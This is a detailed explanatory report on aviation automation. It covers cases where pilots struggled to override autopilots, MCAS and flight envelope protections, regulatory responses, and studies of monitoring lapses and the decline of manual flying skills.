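The go-around lever sat just below the knobs of the thrust levers, and a pilot gripping the knobs or pulling them back moved his fingers in the direction that triggered it. When the first officer triggered it, thrust increased and the aircraft levelled off above the descent path. The captain noticed and told him to disengage go-around mode. Then one of the pilots engaged the autopilots, possibly expecting them to bring the aircraft back to the path. The investigators could not establish which one. Go-around mode was still active, so the autopilots began commanding a climb.

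The first officer was pushing the column forward, and the captain told him to push harder. As the first officer lowered the elevator, the autopilot trimmed the stabiliser the other way. For a while the two inputs roughly cancelled out and the aircraft even descended, which hid how far the stabiliser had moved.

Disconnecting the autopilots 56 seconds before impact stopped the trimming but left the stabiliser where it was. The first officer reported that he still could not push the nose down. As the speed fell, the wing met the air at too steep an angle, and a protection called alpha floor increased thrust to prevent a stall. Because the engines hung below the wings, the extra thrust also raised the nose. The captain took over without knowing the stabiliser's position. He reduced thrust, gave up on landing and then added thrust again, and the nose rose to almost 53 degrees. The crew needed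 sustained nose-down trim, but the captain trimmed only in short bursts.

According to the FAA's *Airbus 300B4-622R*, a review of the accident, a push of more than 15 kilograms on the column would have disconnected the autopilot in any mode except landing and go-around. In those two modes, Airbus let pilots override the autopilot's elevator commands to protect against a malfunction, but the automatic trim kept running. The operating manual warned of this danger. The captain had also flown Boeing 747s, where he could overpower the autopilot, and the investigators thought he might have expected to do the same on the Airbus.

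The crew had few other clues. The sound that normally accompanied electric trimming did not play while the autopilot was flying, and the turning trim wheels were outside the pilots' forward view in a dark cockpit. The first officer apparently tried the trim switch on his control wheel three times, but the switch did not work with the autopilot engaged. The crew also seem to have made a mode error by trying to select landing mode, which could not cancel go-around mode directly.

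Three other Airbus crews had already fought their autopilots in this way and survived. Near Moscow in 1991, an A310's nose rose to about 88 degrees and its speed fell to 30 knots. The aircraft climbed and stalled four times before the crew recovered. In June 1993, Airbus offered a modification that would make the autopilot disconnect in go-around mode above 400 feet if a pilot pushed the controls with 15 kilograms of force. Airbus recommended the modification but did not require it, and China Airlines decided to wait to install it until the computers needed repair. When the struggle began at Nagoya, the aircraft was high enough for the modification to have worked.

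The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission listed the missing modification among twelve causal factors, along with the captain's late takeover and poor coordination between the pilots. The crew could have prevented the accident by immediately disconnecting the autopilots and retrimming. But the commission doubted that routine training could prepare crews for such rare situations, and it asked for a redesign that accounted for how people think under stress.

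### The rule after Nagoya

When Airbus certified the A300-600R, the American rule for autopilots was the FAA's *Automatic pilot system* (1978). It required pilots to be able to disengage the autopilot quickly, and the A300-600R had a disconnect button for this. The rule did not specify what should happen if pilots pushed against the autopilot before disengaging it, as the A300-600R's crew did.

The FAA rewrote the rule, § 25.1329, in 2006. The Federal Register's *Safety Standards for Flight Guidance Systems* (2006) explains why, citing Nagoya and a 1996 upset in which an American Airlines MD-11 pitched sharply during a descent on autopilot, injuring four people. AIN's *Autopilot safety fears prompt airworthiness rewrite* (2006) gives another reason, a fatal 1999 upset of a Greek government jet that began when a pilot pulled back on the controls.

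The current federal rule, published online in the eCFR as *Flight guidance system*, still requires quick-disconnect controls. It adds that the autopilot "may not create a potential hazard" when the crew applies force to override it, and it sets the same condition for automatic thrust. Disengaging the autopilot in normal conditions must cause no more than a minor disturbance to the flight path, and both a light and a sound must warn the pilots that it has disengaged.

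The manufacturer Dassault objected to the FAA's view that overriding an engaged autopilot was a normal event. It argued that pilots were responsible for knowing the system and following procedure. The FAA replied that pilots sometimes override the autopilot without disconnecting it first, to avoid another aircraft or to "assist" the autopilot, and that the result must still be safe. The accident record supports the FAA. The Nagoya crew had a written warning and a disconnect button but still pushed against an engaged autopilot for half a minute.

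The FAA's *AC 25.1329-1C* (2014), the non-binding guidance on meeting the rule, advises that the autopilot disconnect when the pilot applies significant force to the controls. It considers 25 pounds suitable on some aircraft, with higher forces acceptable on approach and in a go-around to avoid accidental disconnections. A weaker but prolonged push must not become dangerous either, so the automatic trim should not run against the pilot. At Nagoya, this trim provision would have mattered as much as the disconnection.

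The 2006 rule applies to new designs and some modified ones, though a manufacturer can be excused from parts that are impractical for a modified aircraft. It covers only autopilots, flight directors and automatic thrust, so a computer that trims the stabiliser while the pilot flies by hand comes under other rules. One of them, § 25.672, requires that pilots be able to initially counter a failure without exceptional skill or strength, either by switching the system off or by moving the controls in the normal way.

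### MCAS on the 737 MAX

Boeing fitted such a computer function to the 737 MAX, whose larger engines tended to push the nose up when the wing was already at a steep angle to the air. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) countered this by trimming the stabiliser nose-down. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), which covers how Boeing and the FAA had assessed the system, describes how it worked.

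MCAS worked only with the autopilot off and the flaps retracted. It started when a sensor on the nose measured an angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) above a threshold. A high reading from one of the aircraft's two sensors was enough. MCAS then trimmed nose-down for up to about ten seconds. The pilot could stop or reverse this with the trim switch on the control wheel, but if the reading was still high five seconds after the pilot released the switch, MCAS trimmed again. If a faulty sensor was stuck at a high reading, the cycle could repeat indefinitely.

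Pulling back on the control column, a pilot's most natural response to a falling nose, did not stop MCAS. On earlier 737s, pulling back cut off electric nose-down trim, but Boeing disabled that feature for MCAS because the system was designed to work while a pilot was pulling.

### Lion Air 610 and Ethiopian 302

The fault first appeared on a Lion Air flight the evening before the accident. The left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right, and the captain's column shook throughout the flight, falsely warning of a stall. After several rounds of unwanted trimming, the captain used two cutout switches to disconnect the electric trim. When he switched it back on, the problem returned, so he disconnected it again. The crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight and landed safely.

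On 29 October 2018, another crew took the same aircraft out of Jakarta as Lion Air flight 610. Their column shook too, and their airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. When they retracted the flaps, MCAS trimmed nose-down for ten seconds. They trimmed back, MCAS started again, and they extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which kept it inactive. After they retracted the flaps again, MCAS trimmed nose-down more than 20 times in six minutes. The pilots countered each movement, though the last few only in part, and never used the cutout switches. The aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

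Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, after Boeing and the FAA had told airlines about the danger. Soon after take-off from Addis Ababa, the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59 degrees above the right sensor's. MCAS trimmed nose-down for nine seconds, and the captain reversed only part of the movement. After a second MCAS command, the crew discussed the cutout switches, then used them.

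The switches stopped MCAS but also disabled the pilots' electric trim. The stabiliser was still too far nose-down, so the pilots had to keep pulling back on the control column. Take-off thrust was still set and the aircraft was flying very fast, which increased the load on the tail and made the stabiliser harder to trim by hand. About 32 seconds before impact, the flight recorder registered two short electric trim inputs, a sign that the switches were no longer in the cutout position. Five seconds later, MCAS trimmed nose-down again. All 157 people on board died. As at Nagoya, the crew had stopped the computer for a time without reversing its changes to the stabiliser.

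Investigators disagree about how much the Ethiopian crew could have done. In their final report, Ethiopia's investigators blamed repeated MCAS commands caused by the false reading, according to the summary in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*. The NTSB told them that the crew could have recovered by following existing procedures, according to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*. The NTSB also concluded that a bird had most likely broken off the sensor's vane, and noted that Boeing had given airlines information about MCAS four months before the crash.

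The NTSB's claim about recovery is plausible, since an earlier crew with less information had saved their aircraft. But crews succeeded in only one of three encounters, a poor record for a procedure that was expected to make the failure manageable. The NTSB itself had criticised that expectation in 2019.

### Three seconds

Boeing had classed an unwanted MCAS activation as "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic", because it assumed that pilots would readily recognise the problem, hold the nose up with the column, trim away the force immediately and follow a memorised procedure if the unwanted trimming continued. FAA guidance allowed these assumptions. It stated that pilots would relieve unusual control forces at once, so the forces would not last long.

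KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the Indonesian investigators' report on Lion Air 610, found that Boeing expected crews to respond correctly within three seconds, as quoted by AirInsight. The accident crew and the previous evening's crew each took about eight seconds, according to NDTV's *Indonesia's Lion Air Crash Report Recommends Redesign, Better Pilot Training*. The investigators found the delay understandable because the pilots first countered the force with the column and only then used the trim switch.

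The difference matters when a command lasts ten seconds. A pilot who trims after three seconds interrupts it less than a third of the way through, but after eight seconds most of the movement has already happened. Still, a slow first response was not enough by itself to bring down either flight. The evening crew were just as slow and survived, and the crew of Lion Air 610 went on countering MCAS for several minutes. They needed to work out that the trimming had a single cause and would continue.

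Boeing's simulator tests did not measure how long that would take. Engineers moved the stabiliser as MCAS would, and the test pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column force and watched the nose drop. The tests left out the shaking column and the airspeed and altitude warnings that a faulty sensor would also set off. The real crews faced all of these at once, and several of the warnings had their own checklists. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how multiple alerts could affect pilots' responses.

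The board's seven recommendations to the FAA included retesting the assumption that pilots will respond immediately and correctly, on other airliners as well as the 737 MAX, developing better methods for checking such assumptions, and requiring displays that direct a crew to the most urgent action. The board's concern extended beyond Boeing because every manufacturer could use the same guidance.

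Boeing redesigned MCAS before the FAA let the aircraft fly again in November 2020. The new version compares the two sensors and shuts itself off if they disagree. It trims only once each time the angle of attack rises too high, and never by more than the pilot can counter with the column. Pilots no longer have to respond to this failure within three seconds, and removing that need is more reliable than training them to meet it.

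### Limits that yield and limits that do not

MCAS was meant to improve handling near a stall, whereas envelope protection enforces limits throughout the flight. On an aircraft with electronic flight controls, a computer reads the pilot's command, compares it with speed, angle of attack and other measurements, and calculates how far to move the control surfaces. Some limits are soft, meaning they make an excessive command harder to give. Beyond 35 degrees of bank, a Boeing 777 pushes back on the control wheel, but the pilot can roll further by using more force. Other limits are hard, and the pilot cannot exceed them. An Airbus A320 in its normal flight control mode will not bank beyond 67 degrees, however far the pilot moves the sidestick.

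Hard limits are most valuable when a pilot needs the aircraft's maximum performance and has no time to work out where the limit is. The crew near Cali had about a dozen seconds to climb over a mountain. They risked climbing too slowly if they pulled too gently and stalling if they pulled too hard. With a hard limit, the pilot can pull the stick all the way back and let the computer hold the steepest safe angle. FAA conditions for one such aircraft, printed in the same issue of the Federal Register as the 2006 autopilot rule, forbid any aircraft behaviour near the limit that would discourage a pilot from holding the stick against its stop.

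Soft limits are most valuable when the designers' limit is wrong for the situation. In 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747SP fell about 30,000 feet over the Pacific after an engine lost power and the crew let the aircraft roll over. They pulled out of the dive at about five times the force of gravity, twice the load the aircraft was designed to withstand in service. The tail was badly damaged, but everyone survived. A hard limit on that load might have kept the aircraft in its dive longer, perhaps into the sea, though a hard limit on bank might have prevented the dive.

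The overall accident record does not show whether hard or soft limits are safer. The fourth generation of jets has a low rate of loss-of-control accidents, but it includes the Boeing 777 and 787, which have soft limits, and emergencies are rare enough that the samples are small. The stronger objection to hard limits is that they depend on correct measurements. If faulty measurements indicate a stall that isn't happening, the computer can push the nose down, and the pilot may be unable to stop it.

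### When the measurements are wrong

On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330, was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia when one of its three air data units began sending false spikes in its data. The autopilot disconnected and the captain flew by hand. About two minutes later, the flight control computers acted on a false angle-of-attack reading and pitched the nose down sharply. The captain pulled back on his sidestick, but the aircraft did not respond at first. It lost 650 feet before he recovered, and it pitched down again less than three minutes later. At least 119 people were injured, twelve of them seriously.

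The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's 2011 report explained how the computers had acted on bad data from one unit although the other two were working. When the computers detected a spike, they ignored new readings for 1.2 seconds and used the last good value. If another spike was present just as that period ended, they could accept it as real. The bureau knew of no other such event in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related A340. The pilot of the affected aircraft could do nothing during the first moments of the dive, but at 37,000 feet he had enough height to recover.

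On 5 November 2014, Lufthansa flight 1829, an Airbus A321, was climbing out of Bilbao when two of its three angle-of-attack sensors froze in nearly the same position. The computers rejected the third, which was working, because its readings differed from theirs. Stall protection activates at a lower angle of attack as an aircraft approaches the speed of sound. As the A321 climbed and accelerated, that threshold dropped to the frozen reading, and the computers lowered the nose.

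The aircraft descended from 31,000 to 27,000 feet, at up to 4,000 feet per minute. The pilots stopped the descent by pulling back on the sidestick, but had to keep holding it back to stay level. After messaging engineers on the ground, they switched off part of the air data system. The computers then reverted to a simpler control setting without the hard limit, and the flight landed safely in Munich. In December 2014, the European regulator introduced a faster version of this remedy as an emergency procedure, which told crews to switch off two of the three air data units. Pilots could have resisted a soft limit more easily at first, but it too would have pushed the wrong way until the false readings stopped.

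On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air pitched down without a command. *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice from the French investigation agency BEA based on preliminary American data, reports that the dive lasted four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it. The NTSB's preliminary report of January 2026, as summarised in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset*, recorded a loss of about 100 feet and 22 minor injuries.

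AeroInside reported that JetBlue traced the fault to one of the two elevator aileron computers (ELACs), which turn pilot or autopilot commands into movements of the control surfaces. The French notice says the dive probably happened as control switched from one ELAC to the other. According to FLYING, Airbus's preliminary analysis suggested that intense solar radiation might have caused the malfunction. At the end of November 2025, Airbus and regulators required urgent changes to about 6,000 A320-family aircraft, including about 545 under the FAA's order. Most only had to go back to earlier software, but some older aircraft needed new hardware.

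The cause is still in dispute. Three passengers have sued JetBlue, Airbus and the computer's maker, Thales, arguing that JetBlue knew of problems with the computers. Their lawyers note that the French investigators named the switchover, not radiation, as AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent* reports. Both explanations may be true, since corrupted data in one computer could have led to the switchover. Either way, the event is weak evidence about hard and soft limits, because no protection is known to have acted against the pilots and the autopilot ended the dive before a person could reliably have done so.

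### Three meanings of override

Pilots, manufacturers and regulators use "override" for three different actions, which fail in different ways.

The simplest remedy is to disconnect the system. For an autopilot, § 25.1329 requires a disconnect button under the pilot's hand, and pressing it takes no strength. But the pilot has to know which system is responsible, and the aircraft stays in whatever condition the system left it. The Nagoya crew disconnected the autopilots when the stabiliser was near its limit, and the Ethiopian crew cut off MCAS when the aircraft was still badly out of trim. Both crews also had to retrim, with little height left to do it.

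Pilots can also overpower the system while it is still running, which is how the FAA's guidance defines an override. They do this by instinct and without having to diagnose the problem, so it suits a sudden swerve to avoid another aircraft. It works only if the pilot's controls remain stronger than the system's for as long as the two oppose each other. An elevator can counteract a slowly moving stabiliser for a while before the stabiliser overpowers it. An autopilot that disconnects when the pilot pushes firmly on the controls avoids this problem.

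The last option is to override the system. Under a hard limit, the pilot's command is only one of the inputs that determine how the control surfaces move, and pulling harder does not give it more weight. The pilot has to change the other inputs or the rules for combining them, as the Lufthansa crew did by switching off air data units. That crew had thousands of feet of altitude in which to work out how. Close to the ground, a crew would need to know the right switches already and reach them within seconds.

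## Monitoring lapses and the loss of manual flying skill

To take over as the Lufthansa crew did, pilots have to notice a problem, work out its cause and fly with less help than usual from the computers. Years of supervising reliable automation may make them worse at all three, as Bainbridge predicted. Researchers have since measured how often people miss a failure in a system they are monitoring, and how well airline pilots fly with the automation off.

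### Watching for failures that seldom come

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, ran two experiments with 40 people using a flight simulation on a personal computer. In four 30-minute sessions, participants steered by hand and managed fuel while an automatic routine looked for malfunctions in another system. The routine caught only some of the malfunctions, and participants had to spot the rest. The share it caught stayed high or low throughout for some participants and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others.

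After about 20 minutes, people working with the steady routine were catching far fewer of the malfunctions it missed than people whose routine kept changing. When monitoring was their only task, people detected malfunctions very well, and the routine's reliability made no difference. They could evidently see the malfunctions when they looked, but missed them when other work competed for their attention and they had no recent reason to check the routine.

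Dekker and Hollnagel object that complacency is only a label. Their objection affects the explanation for the missed failures, but not this measurement, which only counts them. Someone who looks less often at a gauge that rarely needs attention may be dividing their time sensibly and still miss a failure.

The routine in these sessions failed repeatedly, whereas an airline pilot may wait years for a particular fault. Molloy and Parasuraman came closer to the pilot's situation in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996), where the automation failed only once. More people noticed the failure when it happened in the first ten minutes of a 30-minute session than when it happened in the last ten. This was true of a simple monitoring task and of a complex one done alongside other work, but people who did only the complex task noticed the failure equally well early and late.

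Airline pilots' attention drifts too. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) had 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots fly simulated flights and asked them roughly every two minutes what they were thinking about. The pilots were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time when the autopilot was flying, 12% when they flew by hand with the flight director, and 7% when they flew by hand without it. They knew that someone would soon ask again, so pilots' minds may wander more on a quiet night over the ocean.

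The accident record is harder to interpret. *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), an audit of the FAA's oversight of pilot training by the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General, cites a 1994 NTSB study that found monitoring errors in 31 of 37 US airline accidents. But the NTSB had selected accidents that involved the flight crew, so a high share is unsurprising. The accidents also happened between 1978 and 1990, when many airliners had no flight management system. And a monitoring error can mean failing to catch the other pilot's mistake rather than the autopilot's.

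### Why a more reliable system can be harder to watch

As a system becomes more reliable, each check is less likely to find a fault, and pilots get less practice at recognising one. Parasuraman and his colleagues showed that attention follows recent experience, which is nearly always reassuring with a very reliable system. But they compared steady with changing reliability, so their main result does not by itself show that people watch a very good system less closely than a poor one.

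More reliable equipment can still make flying safer overall, even if crews monitor it less closely. Suppose a device fails on one flight in 1,000 and crews miss a tenth of the failures, so that an unnoticed failure occurs on one flight in 10,000. If engineers make the device ten times as reliable and crews relax until they miss half the failures, an unnoticed failure occurs on only one flight in 20,000, although any given failure is five times as likely to go unnoticed. If crews stopped monitoring the device altogether, the rate would return to one in 10,000.

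But if crews had missed only one failure in 100 before the improvement and half of all failures afterwards, unnoticed failures would have become five times as common. Wiener and Curry's suspicion that a moderately reliable system could be more dangerous than a poor one could therefore be right, but only if the share of failures that crews miss rises by a larger factor than the failure rate falls. These numbers are invented, and the real ones would differ for each device. A procedure that relies on pilots to notice a failure should be based on the share they miss with the new equipment, because experience with the old equipment may make them look more dependable than they are.

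A later meta-analysis pooled 18 experiments, in aviation and other fields, that compared different amounts of automation. As automation took over more of the work, people performed better while it functioned and worse when it failed. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The harm was most likely when automation not only analysed information but also chose what to do, as an autopilot does when it follows an FMS route. Only about half of the experiments measured how well people resumed the job by hand, so there was less evidence for the harm than for the benefit.

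Researchers also dispute whether the effect extends to experts. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, did not find it among expert operators in a full-scale nuclear plant simulator. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the experiment was not a proper test. The laboratory findings are a good reason to expect pilots to miss some failures, but they cannot establish how often trained crews would do so.

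### Hand-flying and the thinking that goes with it

A 1971 study by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer, which Casner and colleagues took as their starting point, found that different parts of a pilot's skill fade at different rates. The researchers trained people to fly on instruments, stopped their flying for four months and then tested them again. The trainees could still read the instruments and work the controls well, but they had become much worse at recalling procedures, keeping track of their position and doing mental calculations.

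Airline pilots, by contrast, keep flying while the automation does much of the work. Casner and colleagues studied whether this was enough to preserve their skills. The 16 volunteers were pilots from US airlines who averaged about 17,800 flight hours. Each spent about five hours in the study, including sessions in a full-motion simulator. A second pilot in the simulator carried out requests but had instructions not to point out problems.

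The pilots could still control the aircraft fairly well. When they flew an approach by hand, they rarely strayed far from the two radio beams, and those who did quickly noticed and went around. They flew the go-arounds less precisely, missing 14 of 64 assigned speeds by more than 10 knots. Casner and colleagues described the skills as rusty but largely intact.

The pilots did much worse when they had to navigate with radio beacons and paper charts instead of the FMS. Only one of the 16 completed the arrival, approach and go-around without a significant error. Seven were off by two miles or more in locating the point where they had to abandon the approach, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Nearly all of them could tune and follow a beacon, but they went wrong because they lost track of where they were on the chart and what came next. None of them had been practising this kind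 of navigation. Airline crews seldom need it, though the crew near Cali did.

Casner and colleagues then gave the pilots faulty instruments and secretly disabled the warnings that would have identified the faults. When one altimeter lagged, all 16 pilots said something was wrong, but only 11 checked it against the others. Twelve strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude, including all five who had not checked.

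In another test, a blockage made every airspeed reading wrong. Again all 16 pilots commented on it, yet 15 let the aircraft slow until the stall warning shook the control column. At the first warning, 14 lowered the nose, but only five added thrust. Half the pilots triggered the warning at most twice, and the other half triggered it four to 13 times. Pilots who said they sometimes practised puzzling instrument indications at their airlines did no better than the others, perhaps because airlines rehearse the same few failures.

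Pilots whose minds had wandered more often during the flights also made more navigation errors (correlation 0.56) and got more stall warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggested that pilots who stop following what the automation is doing gradually lose the ability to do those tasks themselves. Testing 16 people on a single day cannot show whether this happened over their careers, though it is plausible. Some pilots may simply be both less attentive and worse at solving problems.

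### Precision on the approach

Haslbeck and Hoermann found clearer losses in hand-flying. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), they tested 126 pilots whom one European airline had chosen at random, which kept confident volunteers from dominating the sample. Half the groups flew the short-haul Airbus A320 and half the long-haul A340. The averages below come from *Stirring the Pot* (2018), a later analysis of the same pilots by Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar.

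| Group | Pilots | Total flight hours | Landings in past 30 days | Years since flight school |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A320 first officers | 39 | 3,438 | 16.1 | 5.8 |
| A340 first officers | 28 | 7,204 | 2.4 | 12.2 |
| A320 captains | 30 | 11,276 | 16.6 | 18.1 |
| A340 captains | 29 | 14,969 | 3.5 | 24.4 |

Comparing the four groups helped separate the effect of recent practice from the effects of experience and time since training. A320 captains had left flight school longer ago than A340 first officers but landed about seven times as often. If skill depended only on time since flight school, the captains should have flown worse than the first officers.

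Each pilot flew a simulated approach to Munich in gusty wind, with cloud down to 270 feet. The autopilot and flight director failed eight minutes before touchdown, and the pilots had to follow the landing guidance beams by hand as accurately as they could. Fleet type was the strongest predictor of accuracy, and the long-haul pilots did worse. Recent practice predicted performance better than total flight hours or years since flight school.

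*A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, by Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, compared the extremes, 27 long-haul captains and 30 short-haul first officers. The licensing limit allows a deviation of one dot, a mark on the instrument's scale, on either side of each beam. Seven captains and two first officers exceeded it. The captains' overall tracking error was more than twice that of the first officers. This comparison probably shares many of its pilots with the larger study, so it adds little independent confirmation.

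Several differences between the groups make the result harder to interpret. The A340 weighs more than four times as much as the A320, although Airbus designed the two to handle alike. In the comparison of extremes, the first officers' recent simulator sessions had included hand-flying, while the captains' had concentrated more on decisions. Recent training may therefore explain part of the gap, along with everyday flying.

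The full title of *Flying the Needles* also attributes the erosion to flight deck automation, which goes a little beyond the data. Both fleets were highly automated, and the clearest difference between them was how often the pilots landed. Automation matters because it reduces long-haul pilots' practice, but they would still make only a few landings a month in a less automated aircraft.

Other studies with weaker designs found similar results. In *Impact of Glass Cockpit Experience on Manual Flight*, Young, Fanjoy and Suckow (2006) had an instructor rate 110 airline, corporate and military pilots in a training device with old-fashioned round dials. Those who tended to use more automation scanned the instruments less effectively and had weaker manual skills. But pilots used to electronic displays may have struggled partly because the dials were unfamiliar.

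### How far the studies agree

Casner's pilots seem to have kept a skill that Haslbeck and Hoermann's long-haul pilots had partly lost. Much of the disagreement comes from how the researchers measured it. Casner and colleagues counted an approach error only when the needle reached the end of its scale, whereas the European researchers recorded continuous tracking error and used the one-dot limit, so a pilot could pass Casner's test and fail theirs on the same approach. The 747-400 sample was also small, and every pilot in it flew a highly automated aircraft, so it had no comparison group with more manual practice.

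The studies suggest that experienced pilots who have flown little by hand can usually still control the aircraft, though less precisely. Their abilities to diagnose problems and keep track of the flight seem to decline more easily, but the evidence for this in airline pilots comes largely from 16 people. The European tests did not examine those skills. They also began with an obvious failure and gave pilots several minutes to settle down, so they measured how well pilots flew after taking over and provide little evidence of how quickly pilots could begin to do so.

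Pilots' opinions of their own skill are a poor substitute for such tests. In an account published by the Flight Safety Foundation, Michael Gillen describes asking 30 US airline pilots to fly five basic manoeuvres in a simulator without a flight director, automatic throttle, map or advance briefing on the manoeuvre. On a five-point scale where 4 met the FAA's standard, their average scores ranged from 2.4 for holding patterns to 3.2 for take-offs. Yet 80% had said they typically flew by hand below 10,000 feet. They may have done so with the flight director on, which is much easier.

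Claims about the whole industry are weaker still. Senior FAA officials told the inspector general's auditors that airline pilots use automation 90% of the time, but acknowledged that no industry-wide analysis supported the figure. Researchers often cite Asiana 214 and Air France 447 as evidence of fading skills. Both crews handled their aircraft badly, but the accident reports cannot show that the same pilots would have done better ten years earlier or with more practice.

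### What regulators have required

In January 2013, the FAA sent airlines a safety alert encouraging more hand-flying, both in training and on ordinary flights. Three years later, the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General reported that the FAA still had not determined whether airlines had followed the advice. Its auditors visited nine randomly selected carriers. Only two analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot, and none specified how much simulator time pilots should spend hand-flying in initial training. Of 19 simulator training plans, only five specifically mentioned monitoring.

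Pilots could also pass tests despite a lack of practice in manual flying. A pilot who conducted evaluations for the FAA told the auditors that most pilots "turn on the autopilot as soon as they can" to reduce the chance of an error. An airline could therefore see its pilots pass without knowing how well they flew by hand.

The FAA had already adopted stronger training requirements in November 2013, though airlines had until 2019 to comply. Pilots must use a simulator to practise hand-flown arrivals and departures, slow flight, recovery from stalls and other upsets, and flying with unreliable airspeed readings. The rule also requires the pilot who is not flying to monitor the aircraft, but it does not require airlines to grade that monitoring separately.

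The inspector general asked the FAA for measurable standards for monitoring and a way to judge whether pilots got enough manual training. The FAA declined to base training on monitoring metrics and offered to define monitoring duties instead. On manual skills, it answered that the 2013 rule already met the request. The inspector general considered neither answer sufficient. The objection about manual skills was reasonable, since a list of required manoeuvres does not show how much practice a pilot needs to stay proficient.

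The FAA issued more detailed guidance in November 2022 in its circular *Flightpath Management* (AC 120-123). *New Guidance for Flight Path Management* (Werfelman, 2022) reported that a draft had suggested more opportunities for manual flying. In the final version, the FAA advises each airline to identify suitable opportunities for hand-flying on ordinary flights. It also warns against policies that deal only with how to use the automation, because they can make the automation seem responsible for the flight path.

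The FAA still listed the circular as active in October 2025. US airlines had to meet binding requirements for manual flying in the simulator, but the circular is only advisory, so they had considerable freedom to decide how much their pilots flew by hand with passengers aboard.

### The risk of practising with passengers aboard

Two of the nine airlines that the auditors visited used that freedom to discourage hand-flying in normal conditions. One told its pilots to use the highest level of automation and to fly by hand only in "low-threat" environments, but acknowledged that they rarely if ever flew in such environments.

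This caution has some basis. Hand-flying occupies one pilot and gives the other more to watch, at a time when both may need to listen to the controller or look for traffic. In the arrivals that Casner and colleagues tested, pilots missed assigned altitudes by more than 300 feet one time in 48 with the autopilot, five times in 48 when flying by hand with the flight director, and five times in 48 when flying by hand without it. With so few pilots, the difference was not statistically significant. But the errors averaged more than 700 feet, and another aircraft may be only 1,000 feet above or below. The risk remains in good weather, as the Asiana approach showed, though more practice might have helped that pilot.

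Airspace rules also limit pilots' opportunities to fly manually. Airlines require the autopilot at high altitudes where aircraft fly 1,000 feet apart, and many arrival routes now depend on precise automated navigation. By the 2016 audit, the FAA had introduced more than 1,550 such procedures.

Eleven of Casner's 16 pilots said they at least sometimes flew by hand with the flight director on to keep their skills sharp, but only two said they did so with it off. A pilot following the flight director's bars practices handling the controls but doesn't have to work out from the instruments what the aircraft needs. Casner and colleagues doubted that this was enough to maintain the skill. Turning the flight director off gives better practice but leaves more room for error, so an airline has good reason to choose carefully when pilots do it.

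None of these studies measured whether the skill gained from extra hand-flying prevents more accidents than the practice might cause. Long-haul pilots could gain only a little practice this way. In the Munich tests, the hand-flown descent from 3,000 feet to just above the runway took a little under four minutes. A long-haul pilot who flew every landing that way would get roughly 9 to 13 minutes of practice a month, compared with about an hour for a short-haul pilot. Haslbeck and Hoermann recommended training aimed at manual skills, or letting long-haul crews fly short-haul routes more often. A single simulator session can include more approaches than a long-haul pilot flies in a month, and an error there puts no passengers at risk.

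## How long a pilot needs to take over

A take-over works only if there is enough time for the pilot to notice that something is wrong, understand what it is, decide what to do and move the controls, and for the aircraft to respond. If these five steps take 15 seconds and an accident becomes unavoidable after 12, even a well-chosen action comes too late.

The length of each part depends on the event. A pilot feels a sudden roll at once but may take a minute to notice a slow loss of speed. Moving the controls seldom takes more than a second or two, but the aircraft can take much longer to respond, especially if its engines are at idle. When manufacturers show that an airliner can climb away from an abandoned landing, US rules let them count only the thrust available eight seconds after the pilot moves the thrust levers. The crew at Bangalore discovered their problem ten seconds before impact,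 so they would have spent most of that time waiting for thrust.

Pilots do not always go through these steps in order. A startled pilot may pull on the controls before understanding the problem, and a wrong first action can both waste time and reduce the time available.

### A model of recovery from failure

In a 1998 study of air traffic control, a National Research Council panel built a model around this comparison to find out whether controllers could still keep aircraft apart after part of their automation failed. The panel traced how more automation would change several conditions, and how those changes would affect the two times.

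| Condition | Likely effect of more automation | Effect on the two times |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic density | Rises, or stays the same if automation only smooths out bunching | Less time available if density rises |
| Airspace complexity | Rises as aircraft leave the standard routes | More time required, because controllers find the traffic harder to follow |
| Workload | Falls as automation takes over tasks, but rises with denser traffic | More or less time required |
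| Awareness of the traffic | Falls, unless better displays or a lighter workload make up for it | More time required if awareness falls |
| Manual skill | Fades with disuse | More time required |

The panel plotted the time needed to recover from a failure and the time available against the level of automation. As automation increases, the time needed rises and the time available falls. If the time needed exceeds the time available, people can no longer recover from the failure. In the extreme case, aircraft fly so close together that no manoeuvre would separate them safely, however quickly the controller acts.

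The panel called its response-time curve "plausible, but hypothetical" because it had no measurements to base it on and some of the effects could help or hurt. A display that predicts where aircraft will be in ten minutes may weaken a controller's ability to predict this mentally but still make the controller better at resolving conflicts. The panel also expected recovery times to vary with individual skill, help from colleagues, the difficulty of the problem and whether anyone expected it. Research on missed failures and fading skills supports the direction of the curve, but not any particular slope.

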